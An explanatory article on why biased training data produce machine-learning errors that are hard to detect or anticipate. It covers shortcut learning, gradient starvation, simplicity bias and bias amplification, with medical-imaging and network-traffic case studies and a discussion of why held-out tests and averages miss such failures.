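# Why Biased Training Data Makes Errors in AI Systems Hard to Detect or Anticipate

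## What are biased training data, and when is an error hidden?

Training data are biased when they differ in a consistent direction from the population or quantity they are meant to represent. Most current artificial intelligence is machine learning, in which a computer system learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes, so it also learns the distortions in those examples. A hospital, bank or chatbot maker may then deploy a system that works well on most cases but consistently fails on some others, with no outward sign of the problem.

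### How a system learns from examples

A bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, so its developers gather records of past loans. Each record contains facts about the borrower, such as employment and credit history, called features, and whether the loan was repaid, called the label. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the usual next steps. The developers split the records into training data, which the model learns from, and a held-out test set. They may also reserve some of the training data for comparing versions of the model. They train several versions, choose the best, and only then run it on the test set. They report its score on that set, which is the share of correct answers or a related measure. Before release, they may also have to choose a cut-off, because a model often gives a probability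 and the bank needs a yes or no.

A model is a function *f* that turns features *x* into a prediction *f(x)*. A loss function *J(f(x), y)* measures the gap between the prediction and the label *y*, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The training procedure adjusts *f* to make the average loss over the training examples as low as it can. Apart from some technical constraints, the procedure uses only this loss to choose *f*. Bell and Wang (2024) observe in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* that developers have an ideal function in mind, but it is far too complex for anyone to write down. Infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the procedure returns. Much of the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, works the same way. The features are a stretch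 of text, and the label is the next word or piece of a word.

After release, the system processes cases that its developers did not choose. These may differ from the cases used in training and testing, a difference that practitioners call distribution shift.

### Bias and unfairness

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an older, neutral sense to mean deviation from a standard, without the accusation the word carries in everyday English. Their example is a self-driving car intended for use throughout the United States but trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The car could learn local driving customs and follow them in places where customs differ. The data may be unbiased relative to Pittsburgh traffic but are heavily biased relative to American traffic. This mismatch is an engineering fault that could be dangerous, even though it treats no group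 unjustly.

Data with no statistical fault can also lead to unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* considers a bank that bases its lending on accurate data. Black Americans have, on average, less wealth and lower incomes than white Americans, so a model that isn't given applicants' race may still give Black applicants lower scores on average. If past discrimination caused these differences, using the scores to decide who gets a loan may compound the injustice.

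Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world, from societal bias, in which the sample accurately records objectionable social arrangements. The remedies can conflict. Danks and London describe developers who deliberately train a healthcare system on data that depart from present facts because they do not want the system to perpetuate those facts. Similarly, Suresh and Guttag report that Google changed its image search results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women, who made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018.

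Some researchers doubt that the descriptive sense is adequate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that defining bias as a gap between truth and output leaves out the harm that errors do and the social conditions behind them. Birhane's encyclopedia entry, *Algorithmic Bias* (2026), covers both unjust and inaccurate outcomes in a single definition. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards agency NIST, starts from the statistical sense but acknowledges that it does not convey the full range of risks. American law uses different concepts, such as disparate treatment, which means treating a person less favourably than others in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex.

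The objection is a good one against anyone who thinks a statistically clean dataset is enough to make a system acceptable. It is less relevant to how errors go unnoticed, because an error about a road junction can go unnoticed in much the same way as one about a loan applicant. The descriptive sense of bias is enough for that question. People who disagree about justice can still agree on whether data bias is present, once they have agreed on what the data are supposed to represent.

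### Where bias gets into the data

Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) describe a dataset in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* as a sample from a distorted view of the world. The distortion can begin with who or what gets into the sample. Researchers have widely used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, to train and compare image classifiers. About 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite research in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America or Western Europe. Data collected through a smartphone app under-represent old and poor people, who are harder to reach that way. Samples also become outdated, so thirty-year-old data from Boston are a poor guide to the city today.

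Selection can be easy to overlook when software does it. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* (2018) points out that dataset builders often screen pictures with a face detector, so the faces that the detector tends to miss are left out. The paper also cites a finding that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used collection, was 78% male and 85% White.

Training data with the right proportions can still lead to errors. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a representative sample, and that may be too few examples to learn from. Using equal numbers from each group can also fail if the examples are unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some researchers traced the poorer performance of facial recognition on women to training pictures of celebrities. Female celebrities tend to wear more make-up than other women, and the system had learned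 to use make-up as a sign of being female. Make-up was a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

Measurement also introduces distortions. Developers often cannot observe what they care about, so they use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it, as arrests stand in for crimes. In lending, some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal banks. Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have historically made more use of informal lending, so these measures may understate how many loans their members have repaid. If managers at a factory watch one group of workers more closely than the rest, they will record more mistakes by that group, and may then treat the record as a reason to watch them even more closely.

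Labels are also measurements, and people often supply them. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings people gave to earlier candidates, and it underrates women. He collects more records of women, but the model does not improve because the new records carry the same skewed ratings. In the paper's notation, a function *s* picks the cases and a separate function *t* turns the true quantity *Y* into the recorded label *Ŷ*, so improving *s* does not change *t*.

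Earlier decisions also determine which outcomes can be observed. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would be rearrested before trial only if a judge releases that defendant. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Judges may never have released anyone with certain combinations of traits, which leaves no data for estimating the risk for such defendants. Developers can apply the pattern found among released defendants to everyone else, but models often do badly on cases unlike those they learned from. Developers can instead assume that everyone the judges detained would have offended, which Mitchell and colleagues consider convenient for modelling but unlikely to be true.

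### Random and systematic error

Random errors, such as a clerk's typing mistakes, are far less troublesome than bias. Under the definition that Schwartz and colleagues adopt, random error may distort any one result but balances out on average, whereas bias does not. A recorded value can be written as *m = y + b + e*, where *y* is the truth, *b* is a fixed distortion for that kind of case, and *e* is a random error that averages zero. Over *n* independent records, the average random error shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as many records cut it to about a tenth, but *b* stays the same size. A larger dataset therefore gives a more precise estimate of the distorted value, *y + b*.

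Suresh and Guttag make the corresponding point about models, that if measurement adds only random noise, a model with enough data will converge on what it would have learned from correct measurements. This holds most reliably for noise in the labels, because noise in a feature can weaken the relation the model finds, however much data it has. The problem is more serious when *b* differs between groups, as it does where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. The model then learns a difference between the groups that is partly a difference in how they were measured, and it repeats the resulting error in the same direction in every similar case.

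### Errors that nobody notices and errors that nobody expects

Regular errors ought to be easier to find than erratic ones, but whether anyone finds them depends partly on whether anyone learns the correct answer. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, discusses a firm that scans web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid advertising on hateful ones. When the system classifies a hateful page as harmless, the firm will usually never know. When a system misses credit-card fraud, the customer eventually complains.

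Finding the missed pages by hand is slow. Suppose one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages. Among 20,000 pages, about 20 will be hateful, and the classifier will miss about one of them. A reviewer would therefore have to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged.

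An error like this is hard to detect, in that it occurs without anyone noticing. It may not be hard to anticipate, since anyone who builds such a filter expects it to let something through. Designers fail to anticipate an error when it belongs to a type they never considered. Attenberg and colleagues mention two real cases, expressions of hatred toward dwarves and toward data miners. A team that has never thought of these will not write a test for them. An error can also be hard to anticipate but easy to detect. A new form of card fraud may surprise a bank's modellers, yet customers may notice it when they read their statements.

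Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, typically between 0 and 1. A wrong answer with a low score is a known unknown because the score marks the case as doubtful. Developers can pass such cases to a person. An unknown unknown is a case that the system gets wrong with high confidence and that nobody thought to check. Attenberg and colleagues took the phrase from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary.

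Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) connect the idea to biased data with an example in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. In the training pictures, every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour alone separates the two animals perfectly, so a model may learn to rely on it instead of features such as noses or whiskers. Such a model labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

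Gaps in the data do not always have this effect. Suresh and Guttag expect a model to be more uncertain where it has few examples, and that uncertainty gives some warning. The white dog triggers no such warning because a rule that held throughout the training data applies to white animals of every species.

Such errors also tend to cluster. A model that uses the colour rule will get white dogs wrong as a class, not just one in fifty. Lakkaraju and colleagues base their search method on the assumption that failures from systematic bias gather in particular regions of the data. Attenberg and colleagues found some evidence for this when they paid people to find pages that would fool a classifier. The mistakes seemed to form coherent areas that the model missed completely, rather than isolated cases. Finding one mislabelled white dog therefore helps people find the others, but until someone does,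 the model mislabels them all.

### The checks before an error reaches users

A developer or customer has roughly four chances to catch an error from biased data, though not every system goes through all four. Schwartz and colleagues discuss datasets, testing and human oversight at length, and warn that such practices are not a cure-all, even when combined.

Developers first inspect the data, comparing the make-up of the dataset with what they know of the population and asking where the labels came from. Outsiders can seldom do the same, because developers often do not disclose exactly which data they used, as Danks and London note. Developers then compute a test score by comparing the model's answers with the recorded labels in the held-out set. Once the system is in use, a reviewer such as a radiologist, a loan officer or a judge may look at its outputs one at a time and overrule those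 that seem wrong.

An audit examines the system's decisions in bulk, usually by comparing groups, and outsiders sometimes carry it out. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a program that American courts were already using to predict reoffending. It reported that COMPAS falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this analysis with starting much of the debate on algorithmic fairness.

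## What does a system learn from biased data?

A model learns a biased pattern in its training data when the pattern helps predict the labels. Training reduces the model's average loss, and relying on any cue that correlates with the labels helps do this. If most pictures of cows show grass, a green background may reduce the loss about as well as horns and hooves do. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on a cow at the beach, and calls this shortcut learning.

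Cows stand on grass more often than on beaches. Steinmann and colleagues call such a pattern world-induced, and contrast it with patterns that the collection process creates. For example, if every waterbird picture in a dataset carries a photographer's signature and no land bird picture does, the signature predicts the label perfectly, although it has nothing to do with birds. Training handles both kinds of pattern in the same way, because the examples contain only pictures and labels and don't indicate which features should matter.

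Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore separate the two by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned to use position, so it did well on held-out pictures with the original layout, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other corners.

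### A loss function with two features

A model with only two features is enough to show how this happens. Let the label *y* be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The causal feature *x₁*, the animal's shape, always equals *y*. The shortcut *x₂*, the background, equals *ky* in a share *p* of the pictures and −*ky* in the rest, where *k* is the size of the background signal relative to the shape signal. Logistic regression computes a score *f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*, and its loss on one picture is log(1 + exp(−*y f(x)*)). The average loss is then

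*L = p · log(1 + exp(−(w₁ + kw₂))) + (1 − p) · log(1 + exp(−(w₁ − kw₂)))*

The first term covers pictures whose background agrees with the label, and the second covers those whose background contradicts it. The model does not need the background, because raising *w₁* alone can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

Training by gradient descent starts with both weights near zero and repeatedly adjusts each one to lower *L*, by an amount proportional to the slope. At the start, the slope for *w₁* is 1/2 and the slope for *w₂* is *k*(2*p* − 1)/2. With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 1, these are 0.5 and 0.4, so the weights grow at similar rates. With *k* = 10, the second slope is 4, eight times the first. Each unit of *w₂* also moves the score ten times as far as a unit of *w₁*, so the background's contribution, *kw₂*, initially grows 80 times as fast as the shape's. The background's contribution reaches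 about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, while *w₁* has hardly moved. The model now gives a probability of about 90% to whichever animal the background suggests, and it gets nearly all the contradicting pictures wrong.

By then the slope for *w₁* has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.18. Pictures that the background already explains have little loss left, so they contribute little to it. Pictures whose background contradicts the label each still contribute almost as much as they can, but they make up only one in ten. If the background agreed with the label 99% of the time, the slope would drop to about 0.02. Researchers call this gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defined it formally and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that making one feature stronger can reduce what a network learns about another.

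The shape weight catches up in this example, but slowly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the shortcut's contribution relative to the causal feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time. Halving this ratio therefore requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million. If training stops earlier, the model still relies partly on the background, and a stronger background signal could still reverse its answer when the system is in use.

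Real inputs also contain much irrelevant detail, which makes the problem worse. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each: a perfect causal feature, a shortcut ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 columns of random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than chance, on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and had in effect memorised the exceptions by fitting their noise. New exceptions had different noise, and the model classified only about 30% of them correctly.

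In this experiment, a hundred counterexamples in the training data were not enough to stop the model from learning a bad rule, even though a perfect rule was available. The loss function was partly responsible. Puli and colleagues designed alternative loss functions that discourage very large scores on easy examples, and these reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks.

### Simple cues and complex cues

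Both size and simplicity make a cue easier to learn. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Many researchers credit this bias for the ability of large networks to handle new data, which a network that memorised every detail could not do.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that a network can rely on one feature and ignore another that also predicts the answer. They made each image by joining a handwritten digit and a small picture of a vehicle, one above the other. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks, trained on 50,000 such pairs, reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers swapped the vehicles at random, the networks' answers stayed the same and the scores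 behind them barely changed. The networks had learned nothing useful from the vehicles, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

A second experiment used artificial data in which a simple cue was right 95% of the time and several complex cues were right every time. A cue is simple here if it takes few straight cuts to separate the classes. The networks relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. Without that cue in the data, they learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Networks that rely on the simple cue also stay highly confident when every complex cue contradicts it, as with the white dog that a model labels "cat" in the earlier example.

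Shah and colleagues built these datasets for their experiments and offered the wider claim as a conjecture. Later work supports a weaker version of it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied how reliably a cue predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it. When a cue that was right 85% of the time was sufficiently easier to extract than one that was right 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the first and too little on the second. This effect was stronger in deeper networks. An image network likewise relied too much on the colour of a large circle compared with the more informative colour of a small square, which may help explain why image networks so often rely on backgrounds rather than the objects in front of them.

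Linear models showed little of this bias in the 2023 tests by Hermann's group, which seems to contradict the linear example of Puli and colleagues. The results probably differ because of the data. In the 2023 study, no straight line could separate the classes, so the loss had a single best solution. The noisy data of Puli and colleagues allowed many perfect fits, and training produced one that used the shortcut.

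What a network learns from biased data can depend on the training algorithm and on how visible the added cue is. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares a standard training algorithm with a newer one, Muon, on pictures of digits with an added pixel that gives away the label. Networks trained with the standard algorithm learned the digits better than those trained with Muon when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the joined pictures again and reports a way to make networks use the vehicles as well. The extreme result of 2020 can therefore be avoided, at least where researchers know which cue is missing.

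A larger dataset can stop a system from relying on a simple shortcut, but it can also lead the system to a complicated one that a person would find harder to recognise. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives each rule a fixed penalty for its complexity and a further penalty for each example it predicts badly. The second penalty grows with the number of examples, so more data favours more accurate rules even when they are complicated. In one experiment, a network had to classify handwritten digits as above or below 5. With few examples it relied on the digit's colour, an unreliable cue, and with more it switched to the shape. In a second experiment, each picture also carried a small watermark that depended on its source. The network used shape when the dataset was moderately large, then switched to the watermarks once it had enough examples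 to learn them all. The theory's predictions of the dataset sizes at which networks would switch were quite accurate, with a correlation of 0.976.

### Bias amplification

A model can also exaggerate a pattern it learns, which researchers call bias amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a system trained to identify the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but the system identified the cook as a man in only 16% of its predictions for cooking.

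Suppose 67% of the cooks in the training pictures are women, and some pictures give no clue to the cook's sex. A well-trained model gives "woman" a probability of 67% for each of those unclear pictures. If it must output a single answer, "woman" is the better guess every time, so it labels all of these cooks as women. Clearer pictures reduce this exaggeration because the model can then use evidence in the picture instead of relying only on the average.

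Later studies have refined the finding. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, pointed out that the original measure mixed two errors, guessing the person's sex from the activity and guessing the activity from the person's sex. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created biases of known strength in simple image datasets. They found amplification mainly where a model could recognise the group more easily than the class it was supposed to predict, as expected from simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, models can do worse on one group if its examples are more complex for the model to learn.

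### Hospitals and scanners

The best-known cases outside the laboratory come from medicine. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health scored 0.931 on images from those two places that it had not been trained on, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

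Pneumonia was present in about 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone therefore predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital from the X-ray in more than 99.9% of cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe one clue, a metal token that staff place on the patient or scanner bed and that shows up in the image.

The researchers then tested this explanation by choosing subsets of the images in which the rate of pneumonia was either the same at both hospitals or ten times higher at one. When the rates were the same, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out images. When they differed, its score on held-out images rose, but its score in Indiana did not. Because the two versions differed only in how common the disease was at each site, this result is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the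 drop in Indiana alone.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers repeated the mistake in a more severe form. Many took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt systems of this kind. Their networks had AUCs of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources, but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. The networks relied partly on the edges of the image, the position of the patient's shoulders and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

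A radiologist can at least see a letter or a shoulder in an image, but other cues are hard or impossible to see. Communications of the ACM describes systems that learn to associate tuberculosis with the digital signatures of older scanners, because images of the disease often come from poorer countries that use them. Geirhos and colleagues cite fine-grained image patterns that networks use to classify objects but that are almost invisible to the human eye. People tend to assume that a system that gets the right answers reaches them the way a person would. The same paper describes rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze, until researchers found that they were smelling the paint.

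### Attributes that survive deletion

Developers who worry that a model will treat groups differently often delete the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, from its inputs. But the labels stay the same, and if they differ between groups in a way that the remaining inputs do not otherwise explain, the model can still lower its loss by inferring the attribute from those inputs. Amazon's hiring tool, the standard example, learned from past human decisions and favoured men. Geirhos and colleagues report that removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model found other signs of sex, such as the names of women's colleges.

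Several inputs together can reveal the attribute even if none does so alone. If eleven inputs each indicate the correct one of two groups 65% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them is correct about 85% of the time. A developer who checks each input separately would find only weak associations with the attribute.

Medical images can contain such information in forms that people cannot detect. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which doctors cannot do from these images. On images from outside the training collections, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. Obvious explanations such as body-mass index and breast density did not account for these results, since they predicted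 race with AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.61. Networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that a person could barely make out any anatomy. The information about race could not be removed because nobody knew where in the images it was.

The study showed that the information is available, but not that a network trained to find disease uses it. In 2024, Yang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* that disease models that encoded more demographic information also tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The same year, Lotter's *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-Rays* traced part of the racial signal to how technicians take and process the images. Adjusting for some of these technical factors reduced the rate at which a model missed disease in Black patients relative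 to others. Some of the signal may therefore come from the equipment and how staff use it, rather than from patients' bodies.

### Shortcuts in network traffic

*Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) shows that newer, pretrained models have the same problem in a field that doesn't use images. Network operators use classifiers to guess which app or piece of malware produced a stream of encrypted data. The content is unreadable, so the classifiers depend heavily on technical fields attached to each packet. The researchers measured how strongly each field was associated with the label in 19 public datasets. Network addresses and port numbers ranked near the top in all three kinds of task they studied. An address may identify an app perfectly in recordings from a single laboratory but become useless when the network assigns new addresses.

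They then masked suspicious fields in six of the datasets and measured the accuracy of two models, a pretrained neural network called NetMamba and a simple decision tree. The figures below are for NetMamba.

| Dataset | All fields | Addresses and ports randomised | Server name blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (apps) | 94.7% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (apps) | 98.9% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
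| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN traffic) | 88.5% | 78.2% | 88.6% |
| SurfsharkVPN (VPN traffic) | 96.2% | 91.6% | 97.8% |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malware) | 98.0% | 97.3% | 98.4% |
| Ransomware (malware) | 39.1% | 25.5% | 37.9% |

Randomising addresses and ports lowered accuracy on all six datasets, by less than one percentage point to more than thirteen. Blanking the server name, which the paper also classes as a stable shortcut, raised accuracy on three of them. High accuracy after masking does not prove that a model is sound, because the test data came from the same recordings as the training data, and other artefacts may remain in them.

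The choice of model mattered too. On the SurfsharkVPN data, blanking the sequence and acknowledgement numbers, which keep packets in order, cut NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2% to 85.7%, while the decision tree lost just over one percentage point. Sequence and acknowledgement numbers start from an arbitrary value, and their leading digits often stay the same throughout a connection, so they can help a model recognise a particular recording even though they contain no information about the app.

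Another such field is window size, the amount of data a device is ready to receive. Wang and colleagues compared recordings of the same apps on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. The distribution of window sizes changed far more than that of packet lengths (divergence scores of 2.36 and 0.06). A classifier that had learned to recognise apps by window size could start to mislabel them when users moved to a slower connection, and an operator would have little reason to suspect the connection speed.

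## Why does a biased system still pass its tests?

A held-out test set comes from the same collection as the training data, so it has the same biases. If most of the sick patients' X-rays in both sets came from one scanner, a model that recognises the scanner does well on both. A held-out test catches overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on others, but it cannot catch a shortcut that works throughout the collection. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on pictures with the same layout could have shown whether the network told stars from moons by position or by shape.

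### What a test score measures

Let *P* be the distribution behind the collected data, meaning the kinds of case it contains and how common each kind is. Let *Q* be the distribution of cases that the system meets in use. A model's risk is its average loss over one of these distributions:

*R(f; P)* = average of *J(f(x), y)* over cases from *P*

*R(f; Q)* = average of *J(f(x), y)* over cases from *Q*

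With a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, the risk is simply the error rate. A held-out set of *n* cases gives an estimate of *R(f; P)*, which is typically off by about √(*R*(1 − *R*)/*n*), so a larger set makes it more precise. But developers need to know the error rate in use, which is

*R(f; Q) = R(f; P) + [R(f; Q) − R(f; P)]*

The term in brackets depends on how the collection differs from the cases in use. It does not contain *n*, so developers cannot learn its size by testing on more cases from *P*. Cross-validation, which repeats the test with different random splits of the same data, has the same limit. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat a held-out test as a guarantee only about average performance on future data from *P*.

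### A two-hospital example

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 100 X-rays for a test. The hospitals use different scanners, and most of A's patients are ill while most of B's are healthy. One model predicts illness from the type of scanner alone.

| | Ill | Healthy | Scanner model's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 10 | "ill" for all 100 | 90 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 90 | "healthy" for all 100 | 90 |
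| Both | 100 | 100 | | 180 |

The scanner model is right in 180 of 200 cases (90% accuracy). It finds 90 of the 100 ill patients (90% sensitivity) and clears 90 of the 100 healthy ones (90% specificity). A second model uses the lungs and correctly classifies 88% of ill patients and 88% of healthy ones at either hospital. The scanner model scores higher on all three measures, but it finds none of the ten ill patients at hospital B, while the lung model would find about nine.

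A third hospital buys the scanner model. It has the same scanner as A, and 30% of its patients are ill. The model classifies every patient as ill, so it is right 30% of the time, while the lung model would still be right 88% of the time. At a hospital with B's scanner and the same rate of illness, the scanner model would classify every patient as healthy. It would be right 70% of the time but miss every ill patient.

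The model itself has not changed between hospitals, only the mix of cases. Divide the patients into groups by scanner and illness, and let *Rᵢ* be the model's error rate in group *i*. If the group makes up a share *pᵢ* of the test set and *qᵢ* of the patients in use, then

*R(f; Q) − R(f; P) = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) Rᵢ*

The scanner model is wrong about every healthy patient on A's scanner and every ill patient on B's. Each group makes up 5% of the test set, so the error rate there is 10%. At the third hospital, the first group makes up 70% of patients and the second group is absent, so the error rate rises to 70%.

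A two-point lead could easily be luck on 200 test images but almost certainly not on 20,000 in the same proportions, so a developer who trusted the score would choose the scanner model with more confidence after the larger test.

The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled held-out images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled score can be higher than both because AUC compares sick patients with healthy ones, including patients from different hospitals. Given the rates of pneumonia at the two sites, roughly seven in ten of the pooled comparisons are between a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, and the network can get these right just by recognising the hospital.

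The experiment with varied rates shows how a test can favour the wrong model. In the most lopsided version, 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia. The network trained on this data had an AUC of 0.899 on held-out images, against 0.739 for the network trained on equal rates. On the Indiana images it scored lower than the equal-rates network, 0.641 against 0.732, although the margins of error overlap because the Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

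Scoring each hospital separately would expose the scanner model in the example, but it may not be enough in practice, because the same problem can occur inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common among inpatients than among emergency-department patients (41.1% against 32.8%), and a network could tell the two groups' X-rays apart without a single mistake. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

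Sometimes a model has to use the shortcut to get the best possible score. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the picture does not show, so ignoring the ink could discard real information about the label. But the ink would be missing if the classifier examined patients before a doctor did. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across medical image datasets. Suppressing fragile image features lowered accuracy on familiar data, but the same features made models worse on new data.

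### Subgroups and averages

A system can also fail on cases that are present in the test set, if they are rare enough to have little effect on the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore measured the risk of the group on which a model does worst:

*R_worst(f)* = the largest *Rᵢ* over all groups *i*

Each group combined a label with a known shortcut. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A standard image network averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test pictures but only 60.0% in its worst group. A network trained to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities averaged 94.8%, but scored 41.1% in its worst group, which is worse than guessing. The third model, a language model,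 judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In its training data, words such as "never" and "nobody" often appeared with contradictions. It averaged 82.5% and scored 65.7% in its worst group.

The average barely moves because the group the system fails on is small. Blond men make up 0.85% of the celebrity training pictures. If accuracy on a group of that size falls from 95% to 41%, overall accuracy drops by less than half a percentage point. Checking accuracy on each group in the training data would not have revealed the problem either, because the three models were right about at least 99.9% of the training examples even in their worst groups.

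Sagawa and colleagues then trained models to reduce the loss of whichever group was doing worst. They also tried two ways to stop a model from fitting its training data perfectly, a strong penalty on large weights and ending the training early. These are the results for hair colour:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Standard, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% |
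| Standard, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Worst-group | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

A developer who looked only at the average would choose the second model, which gets little more than a third of its worst group right. The last model's average accuracy is four points lower, while its worst-group accuracy is about fifty points higher. But Sagawa and colleagues could train it only because they already knew the shortcut and had recorded the group of every training example. Someone who hasn't thought of the shortcut can't train on the groups or compute the worst-group score.

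Even accuracy measured separately for each subgroup can mislead when few people in the subgroup are ill. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a subgroup, mostly men with a high body-mass index, for whom a medical imaging model had an accuracy of 0.89 but a sensitivity of only 0.10, meaning it missed about nine in ten of the patients who had the condition. These figures imply that about 7% of the subgroup had the condition, so a model that classified everyone as healthy would have had an accuracy of about 0.93. The margin of error on the sensitivity is as large as the estimate itself. The AUC for the subgroup was 0.77, so a lower cut-off would have caught more of the ill patients.

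### Models with equal scores

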